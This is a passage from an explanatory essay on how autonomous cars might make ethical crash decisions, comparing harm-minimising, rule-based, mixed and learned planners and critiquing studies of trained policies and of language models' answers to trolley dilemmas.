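The researchers wrote 200 scenarios and used 160 for training and 40 for testing. For each scenario, a set of rules selected the manoeuvre that hit the fewest pedestrians as the "utilitarian" answer. Separately, human raters judged which of two manoeuvres was more ethical. The software learned a reward for each manoeuvre from these comparisons, using the same kind of formula as the value-of-life regression.

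The raters' judgements made up 70% of the reward, and basic safety rules made up the other 30%. After two million training steps, the software gave the utilitarian answer in only 42.5% of the test scenarios. When Mbrice and colleagues removed the raters' judgements and trained the software directly on the consequences, its accuracy peaked at 90.3%. They concluded that the raters had rewarded self-sacrifice and inaction over saving the most people, and that the software had learned ethics as people practise it.

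The evidence for that conclusion is very thin. Mbrice and colleagues acknowledge that there were only two raters, both from a college population. The trained software never swerved left, although this was the right answer in half the scenarios, so a program that always swerved left would probably have done better. Faulty training might explain why the software never turned left, but a tendency toward self-sacrifice does not obviously explain it. The two accuracy figures are also not quite comparable, because one is a peak and no whole number of correct answers out of 40 gives 90.3%.

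They also trained a "Kantian" version, whose correct answer was always to stay on course. It succeeded, but so would software that ignored the road completely, and they present this version only as a check that the training worked. The rule is a poor version of any duty-based theory; Ross, for example, would not keep driving at five people if the next lane contained only a parked van.

Other researchers have put driving dilemmas to large language models, the kind of software behind chatbots. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that larger models give answers closer to those people gave on the Moral Machine website. The improvement follows a power law, so each tenfold increase in size removes about the same proportion of the remaining disagreement. But a model that matched the human answers would also favor people of high social status, so closer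 agreement does not always mean better moral judgment.

*Pull or Not to Pull?* (2025) gave models from several companies 27 trolley scenarios, some deliberately absurd, and asked for a choice and a justification. It compared the choices with more than 100 million human votes. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) adapted the surveys by Bonnefon and colleagues, asking models about cars that protect passengers or minimise casualties. Some questions told the model to imagine itself as the passenger, or with family members in the car. A language model has no life or family to lose in a crash, so its answers can show only how well it reproduces human attitudes. These tests all examine written answers, and letting such a model steer a car would be a large further step.

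### Errors, surprises and explanations

The designs differ more in what happens when the car's information is wrong than in speed. Cosmos' *Who should the autonomous vehicle kill* quotes Geisslinger as saying the Munich planner chooses among thousands of possible behaviours in a fraction of a second. Constraints can shorten the search by removing paths early, and a small trained network like the one in the Ethical Decision Head needs only one quick calculation per decision.

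| Design | 50 km/h case without a barrier | Main danger if perception is poor | What engineers can show after a crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest expected harm | Swerves onto the pavement | Small errors reverse close verdicts | The estimates for each path |
| Hard constraint | Brakes | A doubtful detection blocks a safe escape | The rule and what triggered it |
| Mixed score | Brakes at equal weights | An unlikely victim counts as much as a likely one | Each term and its weight |
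| Learned policy | Depends on the training judgements | Unreliable outside the training cases | The training data and the output |

Suppose there is a 5% chance that a shadow on the pavement is a person, who would have a 20% risk of death if the car swerved. The expected harm of swerving is 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.01 deaths, compared with 0.25 for braking, so utilitarians and intuitionists should both want the car to swerve. A constraint that treats every possible person as a real one would forbid swerving. The worst-harm term in the mixed score also ignores the chance that nobody is there, and scores the shadow at 0.20, the same as a real bystander. Designers can instead apply the constraint only when the probability that someone is there exceeds a threshold, but a rule that seemed absolute then depends on a number somebody chose.

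Hölzer, who works for Mercedes-Benz but wrote in a personal capacity, concludes from such uncertainty that braking must be the default. Current systems cannot reliably recognise age or sex, do not always count people correctly, and find small children harder to detect. A car that leaves the road may also skid, roll over or hit someone it has not detected. Utilitarians can accept this argument, since it is about avoiding harm. But it is weaker when the alternative is an ordinary lane change. If the car clearly detects five people ahead and one in the next lane, each with a 20% risk of dying if the car takes their lane, keeping to the default results in 0.80 more expected deaths than changing lanes.

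Hölzer also questions how much the public wants cars to save the greater number of people. He thinks the supplementary material for Bigman and Gray's second study suggests that the reported figures for saving more lives (81.6%) and for equal treatment (17.9%) were swapped. If so, the survey evidence for a rule based on numbers is much weaker than Paulo and colleagues believed.

Unforeseen situations cause trouble for every design. In *Robotaxis Mask the Symptom. Our Cities Need the Cure*, a campaigner's article against robotaxis, Hatlestad (2026) says that Waymo withdrew its cars from US freeways in May 2026 after they repeatedly drove into closed construction zones. Three of its cars later entered another closure in California, and the state banned them from its freeways in November. These were failures to understand the road, not moral choices, but a planner cannot weigh or protect people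 whose situation it has misunderstood. Adding up harm is probably the most robust method when the car detects the people but not the reason they are there. If roadworks send pedestrians into the road, a sum still counts them, but a rule that protects people on pavements no longer covers them. A policy trained on a few hundred scenarios may respond unpredictably.

After a crash, the injured person or a court will want to know why the car did what it did. Engineers can explain this most clearly if the car followed a constraint, because they can name the rule and check whether it applied. If the car minimized expected harm, they can show the estimates. If it used a mixed score, they can show which term decided the result, but they still have to justify the weights. Suryana and colleagues report criticism that it is unclear how the designers of earlier ethical planners selected the principles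 or resolved conflicts between them.

To look for the feature of the scene that caused a learned policy's choice, engineers can rerun the emergency with one feature changed at a time, for instance by moving the bystander or removing one of the five, and see when the choice changes. Rerunning it unchanged shows only that the software gives the same output. A language model can also write a justification, but it may be as unrelated to the cause as the reasons people gave for choosing between identical pairs of tights.
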